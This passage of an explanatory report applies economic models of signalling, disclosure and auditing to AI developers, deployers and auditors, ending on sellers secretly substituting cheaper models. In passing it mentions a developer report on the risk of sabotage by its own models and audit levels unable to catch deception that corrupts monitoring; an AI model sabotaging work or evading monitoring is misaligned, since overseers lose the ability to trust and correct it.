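George Akerlof described this problem in his 1970 article *The Market for "Lemons"*, which is about used cars that keep breaking down. In the worked example, a careful developer's model fails in 5% of years and is worth 5 to a deployer, while a careless developer's model fails in 25% of years and is worth 1. Deployers compete for models, so the price rises to what they expect a model to be worth. If half the developers are careful and deployers can't tell which, every model sells for 3.

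The careful developer spent 2 on safety work, so it keeps 1, while the careless developer keeps 3. If fewer than a quarter of developers are careful, the price drops below 2 and no longer covers the cost of that work.

With more than two levels of quality, the market can unravel in stages. Suppose that equal numbers of models are worth 5, 3 and 1 to a deployer, and that each developer could earn 80% of that value by keeping the model for its own products. At the right price, both sides would gain from any sale. But deployers cannot tell the models apart, so they pay the average value, 3. Developers of the best models can earn 4 by keeping them, so they leave the market. The average then falls to 2, which is less than the 2.4 that the middle group can earn by keeping its models, so that group leaves too. Only the worst models remain on sale, at a price of 1.

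### Signals that careless developers cannot afford

Michael Spence proposed a remedy for hidden quality in *Job Market Signaling* (1973). Employers cannot see an applicant's ability, but if able people find education easier, a degree can reveal ability even when the courses teach nothing useful. Such a *signal* works because it is harder for a low-quality party to send than for a high-quality one.

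A developer could, for example, pay outsiders for every safety flaw they find in its model. In *Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI*, Avin, Belfield and colleagues (2021) proposed such bounties, modelled on the "bug bounties" of computer security. Suppose the reward is $50,000 per flaw, and outsiders find 20 flaws in a careful developer's model and 100 in a careless one's. The bounties then cost the careful developer $1 million and the careless one $5 million.

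If deployers pay 5 for a model with a bounty and 1 for a model without, the careful developer earns 5 − 1 = 4 by offering one. The careless developer would earn 5 − 5 = 0, so it prefers to sell without a bounty for 1. This is a *separating equilibrium*: the two kinds of developer act differently, the deployer can tell them apart, and neither gains by switching. In a *pooling equilibrium*, both act alike and the deployer learns nothing. If *s*₁ and *s*₀ are the costs of the signal to a careful and a careless developer, separation requires

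*s*₁ ≤ (*p*₀ − *p*₁) × *L* ≤ *s*₀, or here 1 ≤ 4 ≤ 5.

Suppose the careless developer finds grounds to reject 40 of the 100 claims, so its bounty costs only 3. Offering the bounty would then earn it 5 − 3 = 2 instead of 1, and the bounty would no longer separate careless developers from careful ones. But if every careless developer offered one, the price of a model with a bounty would fall to 3, which would only cover their cost of the bounty. With equal numbers of both kinds, the market settles when a third of the careless developers offer a bounty and the price is 4. A deployer that sees a bounty can then be only 75% confident that the developer is careful.

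The careful developer could respond by raising its reward by a third, to about $67,000. This would raise the careless developer's cost to 4, enough to deter it, and the careful developer's to 1.33. The reward can't be raised indefinitely, because a developer deciding whether to do the safety work compares 5 − 2 − *s*₁ with the 1 it would earn by being careless. The work is worthwhile only if the signal costs the developer no more than 2. In this example, a signal can support safety work only if it costs a careless developer at least twice as much as a careful one.

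Signals can also waste money. If nine in ten developers were careful and nobody could signal, every model would sell for 4.6. Once bounties exist and deployers treat the lack of one as a bad sign, a careful developer has to pay for one and earns only 4. Unlike the degree in Spence's model, which does not make workers more productive, a bounty has some use beyond signalling because it helps to find flaws.

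### When AI makes a signal cheaper to imitate

Written job applications are a well-measured case of a signal losing its value. On Freelancer.com, where employers hire people for single tasks, tailoring a proposal to a job used to take effort. Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, used a language model to rate how well proposals for coding jobs fitted the job posts. Before language models were common, a proposal that fitted one standard deviation better raised a worker's chances of being hired as much as lowering the bid by $26, when bids ranged from $30 to $250. Once they were common, employers would pay much less for a well-fitted proposal, and a good fit no longer predicted that the worker would complete the job.

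They also fitted a version of Spence's model to the earlier data and simulated the market without the signal. In the simulation, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. More able workers tended to have higher costs, so they were at a disadvantage when workers could compete only on price. Careful developers would be at a similar disadvantage, because safety work costs money.

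Freelancer.com introduced its own AI tool for writing proposals in April 2023. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) reports that the correlation between a tailored proposal and a reply from the employer then fell by 52%. It fell even for proposals that workers wrote without the tool, because employers couldn't tell which proposals were written with it. Employers relied more on workers' reputations instead, which may favour established workers over newcomers. Overall hiring and wages did not change noticeably.

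In *The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling*, Vaccari (2026) models people who can show their ability through written work, which AI helps them produce, or through harder evidence, such as a supervised trial, which they must produce unaided. AI saves less able people more effort than it saves able people, so able people may have to produce still better work to stand out, and the extra effort can exceed what AI saved them. If standing out takes too much effort, both groups submit the same work.

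Hard evidence can once again let employers tell able people from less able ones. In Vaccari's model, it always does so if a less able person would lose at least as much by supplying the maximum amount as they would gain by passing as able. A smaller increase in the maximum can leave employers knowing less, because the company selling the AI tool may respond by serving the less able instead of the able. *Generative AI as Economic Agents* (Immorlica, Lucier and Slivkins, 2024) likewise notes that a tool that only lowers costs can leave its users worse off.

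Safety documents can probably be imitated in the same way. If a language model can draft a long, polished safety report, length and polish are weak evidence of the developer's care. Deployers get something closer to Vaccari's hard evidence by testing the developer's model on their own questions.

### Disclosure, silence and cheap talk

A developer that can prove its failure rate doesn't need an expensive signal. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed separately in 1981 that if proof is free, buyers should treat a seller's silence as a sign of poor quality.

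Suppose that equal numbers of developers have models that fail in 5%, 10%, 15%, 20% and 25% of years, worth 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 respectively. If all the developers stay silent, each model sells for the average, 3. Developers with the two lowest failure rates therefore gain by proving their rates. The remaining models are then worth 2 on average, so developers with a 15% rate gain by proving theirs as well. That lowers the average to 1.5, and developers with a 20% rate do the same. Only developers with a 25% rate have no reason to disclose it, so deployers can infer that any developer who stays silent has that rate.

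But if disclosure costs 1.1, the process stops early. The two best developers still disclose, but the one with a 15% rate stays silent alongside the two worst, because it gets 2 that way and would keep only 1.9 if it disclosed. Some of the costs of disclosure are legal. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, suggest that copyright lawsuits discourage companies from describing their training data, and that disclosing risks could expose companies to lawsuits from harmed customers.

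Developers can also hide more by staying silent when some deployers misread the silence. If half of the deployers assume that a silent developer is average and pay 3, while the rest pay 1.5, the developer with a 20% failure rate gets 2.25 on average by staying silent and only 2 by disclosing. Avin and colleagues describe a related problem with accident reports. A developer that publishes its own accidents may look worse than rivals that publish nothing, so no developer wants to go first. They suggest anonymous reports to a trusted third party, which would help developers learn from each other's accidents but would not help a deployer choose between developers.

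A developer that doesn't disclose its failure rate may simply not know it. If deployers accept ignorance as an excuse, a developer that expects bad results has a reason not to test.

*When Life Gives You AI* reviews evidence from other markets. Makers of healthy food tend to publish nutritional information voluntarily, while makers of unhealthy food often don't. Compulsory labels change what people buy. Restaurants improved their hygiene when inspectors' grades became easy to see. But public report cards also encouraged some healthcare providers to select lower-risk patients.

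Economists call a statement *cheap talk* if it costs nothing to make and the listener cannot verify it. Both kinds of developer want the price of 5, so both will say that their models rarely fail, and the deployer learns nothing. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed in 1982 that cheap talk can still be informative when the two sides' interests partly coincide. For example, a developer that makes the same profit on two models has no reason to lie about which one handles legal questions better.

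### What developers publish

A *system card* is a report that a developer publishes with a model, describing the model's capabilities, testing and safeguards. Writing one costs careless and careful developers about the same. It costs careless developers more only if the card must include results that would put customers off, and if outsiders can check those results.

Wan and colleagues used 100 yes-or-no indicators to measure how much 13 companies disclosed about their leading models of spring 2025. The indicators covered how a company built its model, the model itself and how people use it. Seven companies supplied their own reports, and the researchers compiled reports on the other six from public sources. Two researchers scored every indicator independently and agreed 89% of the time. The companies could then respond, which raised their scores by about 10 points on average.

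Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports an average final score of 41 out of 100. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. The average in 2024 was 58, but the two averages are not directly comparable because 55 of the indicators were new in 2025 and others were stricter. Only 30% of the companies approached agreed to submit a report, down from 74% a year earlier, which suggests growing reluctance to disclose.

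The indicators closest to a deployer's concerns show a pattern.

| What the company disclosed | Companies, out of 13 |
|---|---|
| Tests of the model's capabilities, at release | 12 |
| A list of the risks it considered | 9 |
| A list of safeguards added after the main training | 8 |
| The levels of risk it would treat as too high | 7 |
| Which outside parties it hired to test for risks | 5 |
| Its own tests for risks, at release | 4 |
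| Tests of how well the safeguards work | 3 |
| Tests for risks that outsiders can repeat | 1 |
| How far the training data overlapped with the capability tests | 0 |

Most companies publish lists and flattering results, which a careless developer could publish just as easily. Few publish the kinds of results that would make a careless developer look bad. The nine companies without published risk tests are not necessarily all careless, since a careful developer may also withhold them because of legal risk. The index also measures openness rather than safety, so a company can score well by describing a dangerous model in detail.

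Companies that sell mainly to other businesses scored higher, and the top three, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, are all in this group. Business customers may ask harder questions than consumers do, which would strengthen the incentive to disclose. But the group has only four members, and one company declined to take part, saying this kind of transparency did not suit its focus on corporate customers.

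A *safety framework* sets out what a developer will do if its models become dangerous, such as delay a release if risk reaches a specified level. Publishing one is weak evidence that a developer is careful, since a careless developer can copy a rival's wording. Following it costs money, and should cost a careless developer more, because its models will reach the specified level more often. The framework is therefore a useful signal only if outsiders can see whether the developer follows it.

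Earlier promises suggest that a developer's safety work is hard for deployers to see before they sign a contract. Wan and colleagues cite a study of 16 companies that had promised the Biden administration to protect their models from theft. By the end of 2024, 11 of them had published nothing about how they were doing so. These companies may have kept the promise, but a deployer could not have told which of them had.

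### Certificates and warranties

With an outside certificate, the deployer doesn't have to judge the evidence itself. Suppose the certifier uses the test from the earlier example, which a careful developer passes 95% of the time and a careless one 30% of the time. If a certificate raises the price from 1 to 5, applying is worth 0.95 × 4 = 3.8 to the careful developer and 0.30 × 4 = 1.2 to the careless one. A fee between those amounts deters only the careless developer, even though it is the same for both. The fee must also be no more than 1.8 for the safety work to be worthwhile.

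Without a fee, both careful and careless developers would apply. If the two kinds are equally common, a deployer could be 76% confident that a developer with a certificate is careful, and would pay about 4. So a free certificate is informative but doesn't fully separate the two kinds. All this assumes that the certifier is competent and honest. Tomei and colleagues argue that publishing audit and certification results gives companies a further reason to improve.

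A warranty needs no certifier, because a careless developer has more failures to pay for. A promise to pay the deployer 20 after a failure costs the careful developer an average of 1 a year and the careless developer 5, as the bounty does. But the warranty money goes to the deployer, who will pay 6 for a model with full cover. After expected payments, the careful developer gets the full 5, before the cost of the safety work, and wastes nothing on the signal. The careless developer gets 1, no more than it would without a warranty.

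A warranty of 10 would not prove that a developer had been careful, because a careless developer would offer it too. If deployers took the warranty as proof of care, they would pay 5.5 for the model, and a careless developer would keep 3 after expected warranty payments. A penalty of 10 was enough to make a developer do the safety work because, before training, skipping it saves only 2. Once the model is finished, passing it off as a careful developer's raises the price by much more than that.

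Limited liability makes a promise to pay a weaker signal of safety. A careless start-up with only 4 in assets can promise to pay 20, but with a 0.25 chance of having to pay, the promise costs it at most 0.25 × 4 = 1 on average. The deployer has to consider both what the developer has promised and whether it could pay.

Tomei and colleagues report that AI providers have offered unlimited indemnities to keep up sales. An indemnity is a promise to cover claims that others bring against the customer. If careful and careless developers both offer one, customers cannot use it to tell them apart. Its value as a signal also depends on which claims it covers. A promise to pay for copyright claims costs a developer more if it used disputed training data, but not if it skipped its safety tests.

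### An experiment with buyers

*When Life Gives You AI* tested whether people make good use of partial information about AI systems. The 330 participants each made 30 decisions about whether a skin image showed cancer, whether to approve a loan and whether a hotel review was genuine. For each decision, they could decide themselves or delegate to one of ten simulated AI systems. Good systems were right 90% of the time and "lemons" 15% of the time. Depending on the group, three, six or nine of the ten were lemons.

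Some participants saw only the systems' names. Others saw an accuracy score from outside tests, which was low for two thirds of the lemons but high for the other third. A last group, whose systems included nine lemons, also saw the quality of each system's training data, which identified the good system with certainty. The table gives the share of delegated decisions that went to a lemon.

| Lemons among the ten systems | Names only | Accuracy score | Accuracy and data quality |
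|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 32.1% | 5.5% | not tested |
| 6 | 56.6% | 34.6% | not tested |
| 9 | 92.2% | 84.5% | 7.7% |

The accuracy score helped people choose better systems but didn't change how often they used AI. It raised the number of correct answers per ten decisions by about 1.2 with three lemons and 0.8 with six, but produced no clear gain with nine. With nine lemons, even a system with a high score was right only 34% of the time on average, while the researchers expected people to be right about 55% of the time unaided. Participants without full information still handed over about a third of their decisions to AI.

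With full information, participants instead used good systems too little. Even when they could identify a system that was right 90% of the time, they used it for only 58% of decisions, perhaps because they were overconfident or wanted to stay in control. A careful developer that proves its quality may therefore still lose customers.

The experiment tested only buyers. Prices were fixed and the systems were simulated, so good sellers could not leave the market as they do in Akerlof's account. The participants were individuals earning about ten pence for each right answer, and a bank would investigate a model more thoroughly. But the participants' estimates of the number of lemons barely improved, even though they found out immediately whether each answer was right. A deployer worried about a failure that happens once in several years gets much less feedback.

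## Audits and the incentives of auditors

A deployer can have a developer's safety work audited instead of waiting for failures or relying on what the developer chooses to publish. In an *audit*, the deployer or a third party examines work or systems that are otherwise hidden. The auditor might read test records, interview engineers or repeat some of the developer's tests. The prospect of an audit gives a developer a reason to do the work even in years without a failure. How strong that reason is depends on how often audits happen and whether auditors gain or lose by reporting what they find.

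### The inspection game

In the worked example, the safety work costs the developer 2 a year and lowers the deployer's average loss from 5 to 1. Suppose the deployer pays a flat price but may audit the developer before launch, and an audit detects skipped work 80% of the time. A developer caught this way has to do the work late, at a cost of 2, and loses another 3 in penalties or lost business, so a catch costs it 5 in total. If the deployer audits with probability *q*, the developer does the work when

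*q* × 0.8 × 5 ≥ 2, which means *q* ≥ 50%.

Now suppose the deployer decides case by case whether to audit. An audit costs it 0.8, and catching skipped work in time saves it 4. If the developer skips the work with probability *s*, an audit is worth its cost when

*s* × 0.8 × 4 ≥ 0.8, which means *s* ≥ 25%.

Neither company can settle on one course of action. If the deployer always audited, the developer would always do the work, and the audits would waste money. If the deployer then stopped auditing, the developer would start skipping the work, and audits would be worth their cost again. The only stable outcome is a *mixed-strategy equilibrium*, in which both choose at random, with the deployer auditing half the time and the developer skipping the work a quarter of the time.

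One might expect a harsher penalty to reduce the skipping. But if a catch costs the developer 10 instead of 5, the deployer audits only 25% of the time, and the developer still skips the work 25% of the time. In symbols, let *c* be the cost of the work, *F* the developer's loss from a catch, *d* the chance of detection, *k* the cost of an audit and *S* what a catch saves the deployer. Then

*q* = *c* / (*dF*) and *s* = *k* / (*dS*).

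In equilibrium, the penalty for skipping safety work affects how often the deployer audits, but not how often the developer skips. The developer skips just often enough to leave the deployer indifferent about auditing, and that rate depends on the deployer's costs and savings. A harsher penalty would make the developer more careful if the audit rate stayed the same, but the deployer responds by auditing less. The political scientist George Tsebelis popularized this result around 1990 in papers on crime and policing.

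Cheaper audits reduce skipping. At an audit cost of 0.4, the developer skips the work only 12.5% of the time. Skipping also falls, to 14%, if the deployer receives the 3 in penalties, because a catch is then worth 7 to the deployer. Raising the developer's total loss to 10 would then lower skipping to about 8%. But rewarding the inspector doesn't help in every version of the game. *Rewarding Policemen Increases Crime* (Andreozzi, 2004) presents a version in which it increases offending.

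### A binding promise to audit

The deployer does better if it can commit in advance to auditing half the time, or slightly more. The developer then always does the work, so the deployer pays 0.4 a year for audits and loses another 1 on average, for a total of 1.4. Without the commitment, audits and losses cost it an average of 2 a year. The commitment therefore saves the deployer 0.6 a year, and the developer is no worse off, because it ends up with the price minus 2 either way.

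The deployer's promise to audit has to be binding because the deployer will want to break it. Once the developer has done the safety work, an audit costs 0.8 and finds nothing. A developer that expects the deployer to break the promise goes back to skipping the work. The deployer could commit itself by paying an outside auditor in advance and letting a public lottery decide which releases the auditor examines.

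With a binding promise, a harsher penalty is useful again. If the developer loses 10 when caught, auditing a quarter of the time is enough, and the deployer spends only 0.2 a year. Even larger penalties could allow fewer audits, but limited liability restricts penalties, and larger ones also give the developer more reason to hide what it did. *Optimal Fines under Announced and Surprise Inspections* (2016) finds that higher fines increase spending on avoidance, so raising the fine and monitoring less is not always an improvement.

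Mistaken audits also make deterrence more expensive. If one audit in ten wrongly accuses a careful developer, doing the safety work lowers the chance of an accusation by only 70 percentage points, and the deployer has to audit 57% of the time. The careful developer then loses about 0.3 a year to false accusations and will want to recover that loss through its price.

A deployer can save money on audits by auditing only when the developer makes a particular claim. Robert Townsend's 1979 theory of *costly state verification* concerns a lender that must pay to find out how a borrower's business did. Under the best contract, the borrower owes a fixed sum, and the lender investigates only if the borrower says it cannot pay. Similarly, a developer could owe a fixed penalty after every failure unless it claims that the deployer caused it, and only that claim would lead to an audit. As in Townsend's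 theory, every such claim must be audited, because if false claims went unchecked, every developer would make them.

### When the audited company pays

So far this report has assumed that the auditor reports whatever it finds. In many industries, however, the audited company chooses and pays the auditor, so an auditor that reports bad news may lose a client. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Enron, an energy company that collapsed in an accounting scandal. Enron had paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for audits and $27 million for consulting.

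Suppose an auditor would lose a client by honestly reporting bad findings. If someone rechecks one report in five and always recognizes a false one, the auditor will be honest only if being caught would cost it at least five times the future profits from that client. A small auditing firm may not have that much to lose, in which case either the rechecks have to be more frequent or the auditor's income has to stop depending on the client.

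*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested both remedies together in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, the state had required plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit from a firm that they hired and paid themselves. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average, but taking all the measurements at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, and many auditors evidently skipped some.

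The two-year experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly chose 233 of them for a new system, assigned each of these an auditor at random, and paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees from a central pool. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the least accurate quarter 35,000 and the rest 40,000.

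Under the old system, 29% of readings falsely showed a plant to be within the legal limit. Auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter, when 59% actually did, according to the research summary by Duflo and colleagues. The new system made false reports of compliance 80% less likely. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come from hiring more honest auditors.

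Pollution from the plants then fell by 0.21 standard deviations on average, or 28% by the summary's measure. The dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties, made the largest cuts. Gujarat officially adopted the reforms in January 2015.

The researchers introduced all the changes together, so the experiment cannot show which mattered most. Duflo and colleagues have only non-experimental evidence that the accuracy payments themselves helped. They also argue that the changes depend on each other. Rechecks alone, for example, would be a weak incentive for an auditor whose reputation for leniency still attracted clients.

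Two conditions that held in Gujarat may be missing when a deployer audits an AI developer. In Gujarat, a second team could measure the same chimney with the same instruments, but two teams testing a language model may choose different questions and reach different verdicts. The regulator also had real power over the plants, almost 10% of which had lost their water or electricity for some time in the year before the experiment. A deployer that cannot easily replace its developer's model has no comparable threat, so even an accurate report may change little.

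### Paying for catches or for vigilance

Accuracy payments require someone to recheck the auditor's work. Paying auditors for each unsafe company they catch is simpler, but *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) shows how this can fail. In the paper's model, a government requires AI companies to hire private regulators, which act as auditors. Each regulator first decides whether to invest in good detection methods. The companies see its choice and then decide whether to develop their systems safely.

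Investing costs a regulator 1 and lets it detect unsafe development 60% of the time. A regulator that doesn't invest detects nothing. The government cannot see which regulators invested, so paying them all a flat amount would not encourage them to invest. Bova and colleagues compare two other schemes. A *bounty* pays only for catching an unsafe company. A *vigilant* payment goes to every regulator, but the government takes it back from any regulator that missed an unsafe company. The table gives the regulator's profit under each scheme when the payment is 1.2.

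| How companies behave | Bounty, invests | Bounty, doesn't invest | Vigilant, invests | Vigilant, doesn't invest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Always unsafe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Safe only if the regulator invested | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

The last row matters most, because there the regulator's investment changes what the companies do. Under a bounty, a regulator that invests makes the companies behave safely, so it has nobody to catch and loses its 1. A larger bounty doesn't solve this, since any bounty multiplied by zero catches is zero. The vigilant payment rewards the regulator for the absence of unsafe companies, and investing becomes worthwhile if

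*g* > (*r*ₗ − *r*ₕ) / (1 − *p*ₗ²).

Here *g* is the payment, *r*ₗ − *r*ₕ is the profit a regulator gives up by investing, and *p*ₗ is the chance that a regulator without good methods detects an unsafe company. With the numbers in the table, *g* must exceed 1.

Bova and colleagues then simulated 50 regulators and 50 companies that copied their successful peers. With bounties, no regulators invested in the long run, and companies behaved as if there were no regulators. With vigilant payments, many regulators invested and deterred unsafe development, though not all the time. Once companies had become safe out of habit, regulators could profit by no longer investing, as the first row of the table shows, and unsafe companies then returned.

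A vigilant payment depends on someone discovering what the auditor missed, and the model assumes that the government always does. In the worked example, suppose an auditor can save 0.8 by skimming, a developer that knows this skips its safety work, and this is discovered only if the model fails, which happens 25% of the time. The auditor must then risk losing at least 0.8 / 0.25 = 3.2, four times the cost of a careful audit. Bova and colleagues also warn that private regulators may not want to join a market in which one missed company could threaten their whole business. Bounties, meanwhile, tempt regulators to exaggerate or invent unsafe behaviour.

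### Effort that follows the audit

Even an honest and diligent auditor cannot check everything, and a developer that knows where the auditor will look has a reason to work on those areas and neglect the rest. Payment by results creates the same multitask problem, except that there a bonus, rather than the auditor's attention, directs the developer's effort. *Differentially Private Auditing Under Strategic Response* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) studies a case in which privacy rules make some harms harder to see than others.

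In one model, an auditor publishes statistics about several kinds of harm, such as how often a screening system wrongly rejects people from each group. It adds random noise to each statistic to protect the people in the data, a method called *differential privacy*. Total accuracy is limited, so making one statistic more accurate makes another less accurate. The auditor also has limited capacity to follow up on what the statistics show. It commits publicly to how it will divide both resources, and the developer then decides where to reduce harm. Economists call a game with this order of moves a *Stackelberg game*.

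Each kind of harm has an observability score, η, which is the share of follow-up capacity it gets multiplied by how informative its statistic is. In the paper's worked example there are three kinds of harm, each starting at 1. The developer's effort *m* reduces a harm to e^(−*m*) and costs *m*²/2. Since the developer cares about what the audit might expose and not about the harm itself, its best effort satisfies

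*m* = η × e^(−*m*).

If the auditor treats the three harms equally, η is 0.21 for each, and the developer reduces each to 0.84. Suppose society cares three times as much about the first harm as about either of the others, and the auditor gives that harm 60% of its follow-up capacity and 80% of its accuracy. The developer then reduces the first harm to 0.69 but leaves the others at 0.95.

Compared with an even-handed audit, a concentrated one lowers total harm from 4.19 to 3.97 when harms are weighted by how much society cares about them, but raises it from 2.51 to 2.59 when they are unweighted. The concentrated audit is therefore better only if the auditor has judged the priorities correctly. Even then, people who suffer the neglected harms are worse off than under an even-handed audit.

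Burnat and Davidson propose a method for choosing the division that accounts for the developer's response. It aims to reduce harm, weighted by its importance and by how poorly the audit can observe it. In preliminary tests on artificial data, the method lowered this weighted harm by 5–14% when all harms mattered equally and by 20–44% when they didn't. They note that nobody has yet shown that audits of AI harms use differential privacy. But the underlying incentive arises, with or without privacy noise, whenever a developer can predict which parts of its work an auditor will examine closely, so an auditor weakens it by keeping some tests secret.

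### What AI audits can establish

The 80% chance of detection in the inspection game stands for everything an auditor can see. Casper, Ezell and colleagues sort access into four kinds in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024). With *black-box* access, auditors can only question a model and read its answers. *Grey-box* access adds some information about the model's inner workings. *White-box* access covers everything inside the model and lets auditors train it further, which can reveal dangerous abilities that ordinary questions miss. *Outside-the-box* access covers documents, training data, source code and the developer's own test results.

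Outside-the-box access is probably the most useful kind for a deployer worried about skipped safety work, because it shows what the developer did. Black-box tests show only how the model behaves on the questions the auditor thought of. They can miss rare failures, and a developer that knows the tests can adjust the model to pass them without removing the underlying flaw.

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels to tell outsiders how much confidence an audit deserves. They stress that their cost estimates are very uncertain.

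| Level | Length and cost | What auditors examine | What can still escape them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–600,000 | Answers from several versions of a model, some internal information | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
| 2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Some model internals, safety records, staff interviews | Problems in areas the auditors did not sample; sophisticated fraud |
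| 3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | Any model, system or decision | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself |
| 4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Also tamper-evident logs, hardware checks, unannounced inspections | Methods of evasion that the designers had never thought of |

They recommend level 1 as a minimum for developers of the most capable models and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026, they thought only level 1 could be achieved immediately. They expected level 2 to be ready by the middle of the year if companies invested in it, and thought levels 3 and 4 might be possible during 2027.

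Audits at the two lower levels can find mistakes and sloppiness, but they rely on the company not actively deceiving its auditors, which limits how well they deter. Suppose an audit catches a careless developer 80% of the time but one that falsifies its records only 30% of the time. With an audit every year, a developer that could falsify records cheaply would lose only 0.3 × 5 = 1.5 on average, less than the 2 it saves by skipping the work. The deployer would have to raise the loss from a catch from 5 to at least 6.7 or pay for a deeper audit.

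Auditors' access has improved only slowly. In early 2024, Casper and colleagues knew of no voluntary outside audit of a leading private model that went beyond black-box tests and limited documentation. Two years later, Brundage and colleagues found that most evaluators still had the same access as ordinary users. But OpenAI and Anthropic had given government institutes in Britain and the United States deeper access before some releases. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, had also reviewed an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by its models, including passages that the company kept from the public. Brundage and colleagues count this review among the first level 1 audits.

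Evaluators rarely have more than a few weeks to test a model, and sometimes they have only days. Some developers update the model during a test, which invalidates the earlier results, and developers often won't promise not to train on the evaluators' questions. The developer also decides who gets access next time, so an evaluator that depends on that access has a reason to soften its conclusions even if the developer doesn't pay it.

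### Grading independence

Brundage and colleagues set out rules to limit such pressure on auditors. Payment must not depend on the findings, and lead auditors should hold no shares in the company they examine. Auditing firms should keep audits separate from consulting and should not rely heavily on one client. In other professions, the usual warning level is 10–15% of a firm's annual fees coming from a single client, which may be hard to stay below when so few companies build frontier models. People who move from a developer to an auditing firm should wait before auditing their former employer.

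At level 3, the money has to come from someone other than the developer. It could come from insurers, a regulator-run fund, an industry levy or deployers in high-risk sectors. Brundage and colleagues don't choose between these because there is little evidence on how well they work. The Gujarat experiment supports the idea of a central pool, but it doesn't show who should pay into one for AI.

Factors other than money can also compromise an auditor. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) considers audits of AI agents, including those that other AI agents carry out, and grades their independence from 0 to 3 on three scales. The first concerns who controls the auditor. An outside firm that the audited company pays gets a 2, and only an auditor that someone else appoints and pays, with enforceable rights of access, gets a 3. The second concerns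 shared technology, such as an auditing agent built on the same family of models as the agent it audits. The third concerns whether anyone could have altered the evidence. The overall grade is the lowest of the three, so an honest outsider who relies on logs that the developer could have edited still gets a low grade.

Shared technology matters because similar models tend to make the same mistakes. If the audited system and its auditor each miss a fault with probability *p*, and their misses have a correlation of ρ, the chance that both miss it is

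*p*² + ρ*p*(1 − *p*).

If a developer and an auditor each have a 20% chance of missing a problem, the chance that both miss it is 4% if their misses are unrelated, 12% if the correlation between their misses is 0.5, and 20% if it is 1, in which case the auditor adds nothing. Hiring more auditors of the same kind doesn't help much. At a correlation of 0.5, ten of them are worth fewer than two independent auditors, and no number of them is worth more than two.

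Ghanem and Al-Bander calculate that a typical internal audit of an AI agent, using a human team, a second agent from the same model family and the provider's logs, would report 5.9% of the faults it could in principle see. That figure depends on two values they chose themselves. They assume that 90% of the second agent's misses share a cause with the first agent's, and that the internal team reports 60% of what it finds. They also find that such an audit would reveal nothing in half of the categories of fault. This result doesn't depend on those values, but it is still a result about a model and not a measurement of real audits.

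Authentic evidence can still mislead when it is incomplete. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a provider of verification tools that recorded the contents of web addresses and had to exclude 82 of them because it might have read only part of their content. A signature on such a record proves that nobody changed it, but not that it is complete. Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore want auditors to state what each important record covers and what it leaves out. For a developer's signed test log, for example, auditors would state whether it includes tests that the developer stopped early.

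### Cost, secrecy and box-ticking

At $800,000, the audit in the worked example costs more than the estimates for level 1 and less than those for level 2. Many deployers could not justify spending that much, and a small developer might abandon a product if it had to pay. However, one audit can serve every deployer of a model. If ten deployers like the one in the example jointly decided whether to audit, catching skipped work would save them 40 in total, and the developer would skip the work only 2.5% of the time. But each deployer would prefer the others to pay, so the group needs a way to collect the money. The developer may offer to pay instead, because a credible report works as a certificate and lets it charge more, but this brings back the conflict of interest.

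Developers also worry that auditors will leak trade secrets or the model itself. Casper and colleagues answer that software can run auditors' tests on the developer's computers, which lets auditors study a model's inner workings without being able to copy it. Auditors could also work in secure rooms and accept legal liability for leaks. Companies already share sensitive information with financial auditors and potential buyers under similar terms, so a refusal to share anything is hard to defend. The newer technical methods are less proven, however. Brundage and colleagues report that Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute had tried one of these methods only on small systems that were not in commercial use.

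The objection about box-ticking is harder to answer, because deployers can compare auditors' reports only if auditors share common standards, but a fixed checklist lets developers prepare for exactly what will be checked. In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board inspects financial auditors' work, yet its inspectors have repeatedly found audits that followed procedures but risked missing larger problems. Brundage and colleagues want a similar body for AI, with the power to withdraw an auditor's accreditation. They would also let auditors choose their own tests and widen an investigation when something looks wrong. But the more freedom auditors have, the easier it is for a developer to shop for a lenient one, so this reply works only if someone other than the developer appoints the auditor.

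Audits also go out of date. An updated model, a relaxed safety filter or a new tool can invalidate a report within days or weeks. Brundage and colleagues propose continuous monitoring and certificates that lapse automatically after any important change. From level 2 upwards, auditors would also use statistical tests to confirm that customers receive the same model the auditors examined.

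## Checking which model is served and what is billed

An audit report is of little use to a deployer that receives a different model from the one the auditor examined. Most deployers buy access to a named model over the internet and see only the returned text and a bill. The seller may be the developer, a company that hosts an openly published model, or a reseller that passes requests on to someone else. Model substitution is the best-measured kind of hidden conduct in the AI market because anyone with an account can send these sellers requests and compare the answers.

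### What a dishonest seller gains

*Model substitution* means serving a different or degraded model under the name of the one the customer paid for. Suppose a deployer buys a billion tokens a month at $10 per million. Running the named model costs the seller $6 per million tokens, and running a cheaper one costs $1. The seller makes a profit of $4,000 a month if it always serves the named model, and $500 more if it secretly sends one request in ten to the cheaper one. The deployer may never notice, because cheap models handle many ordinary requests well.

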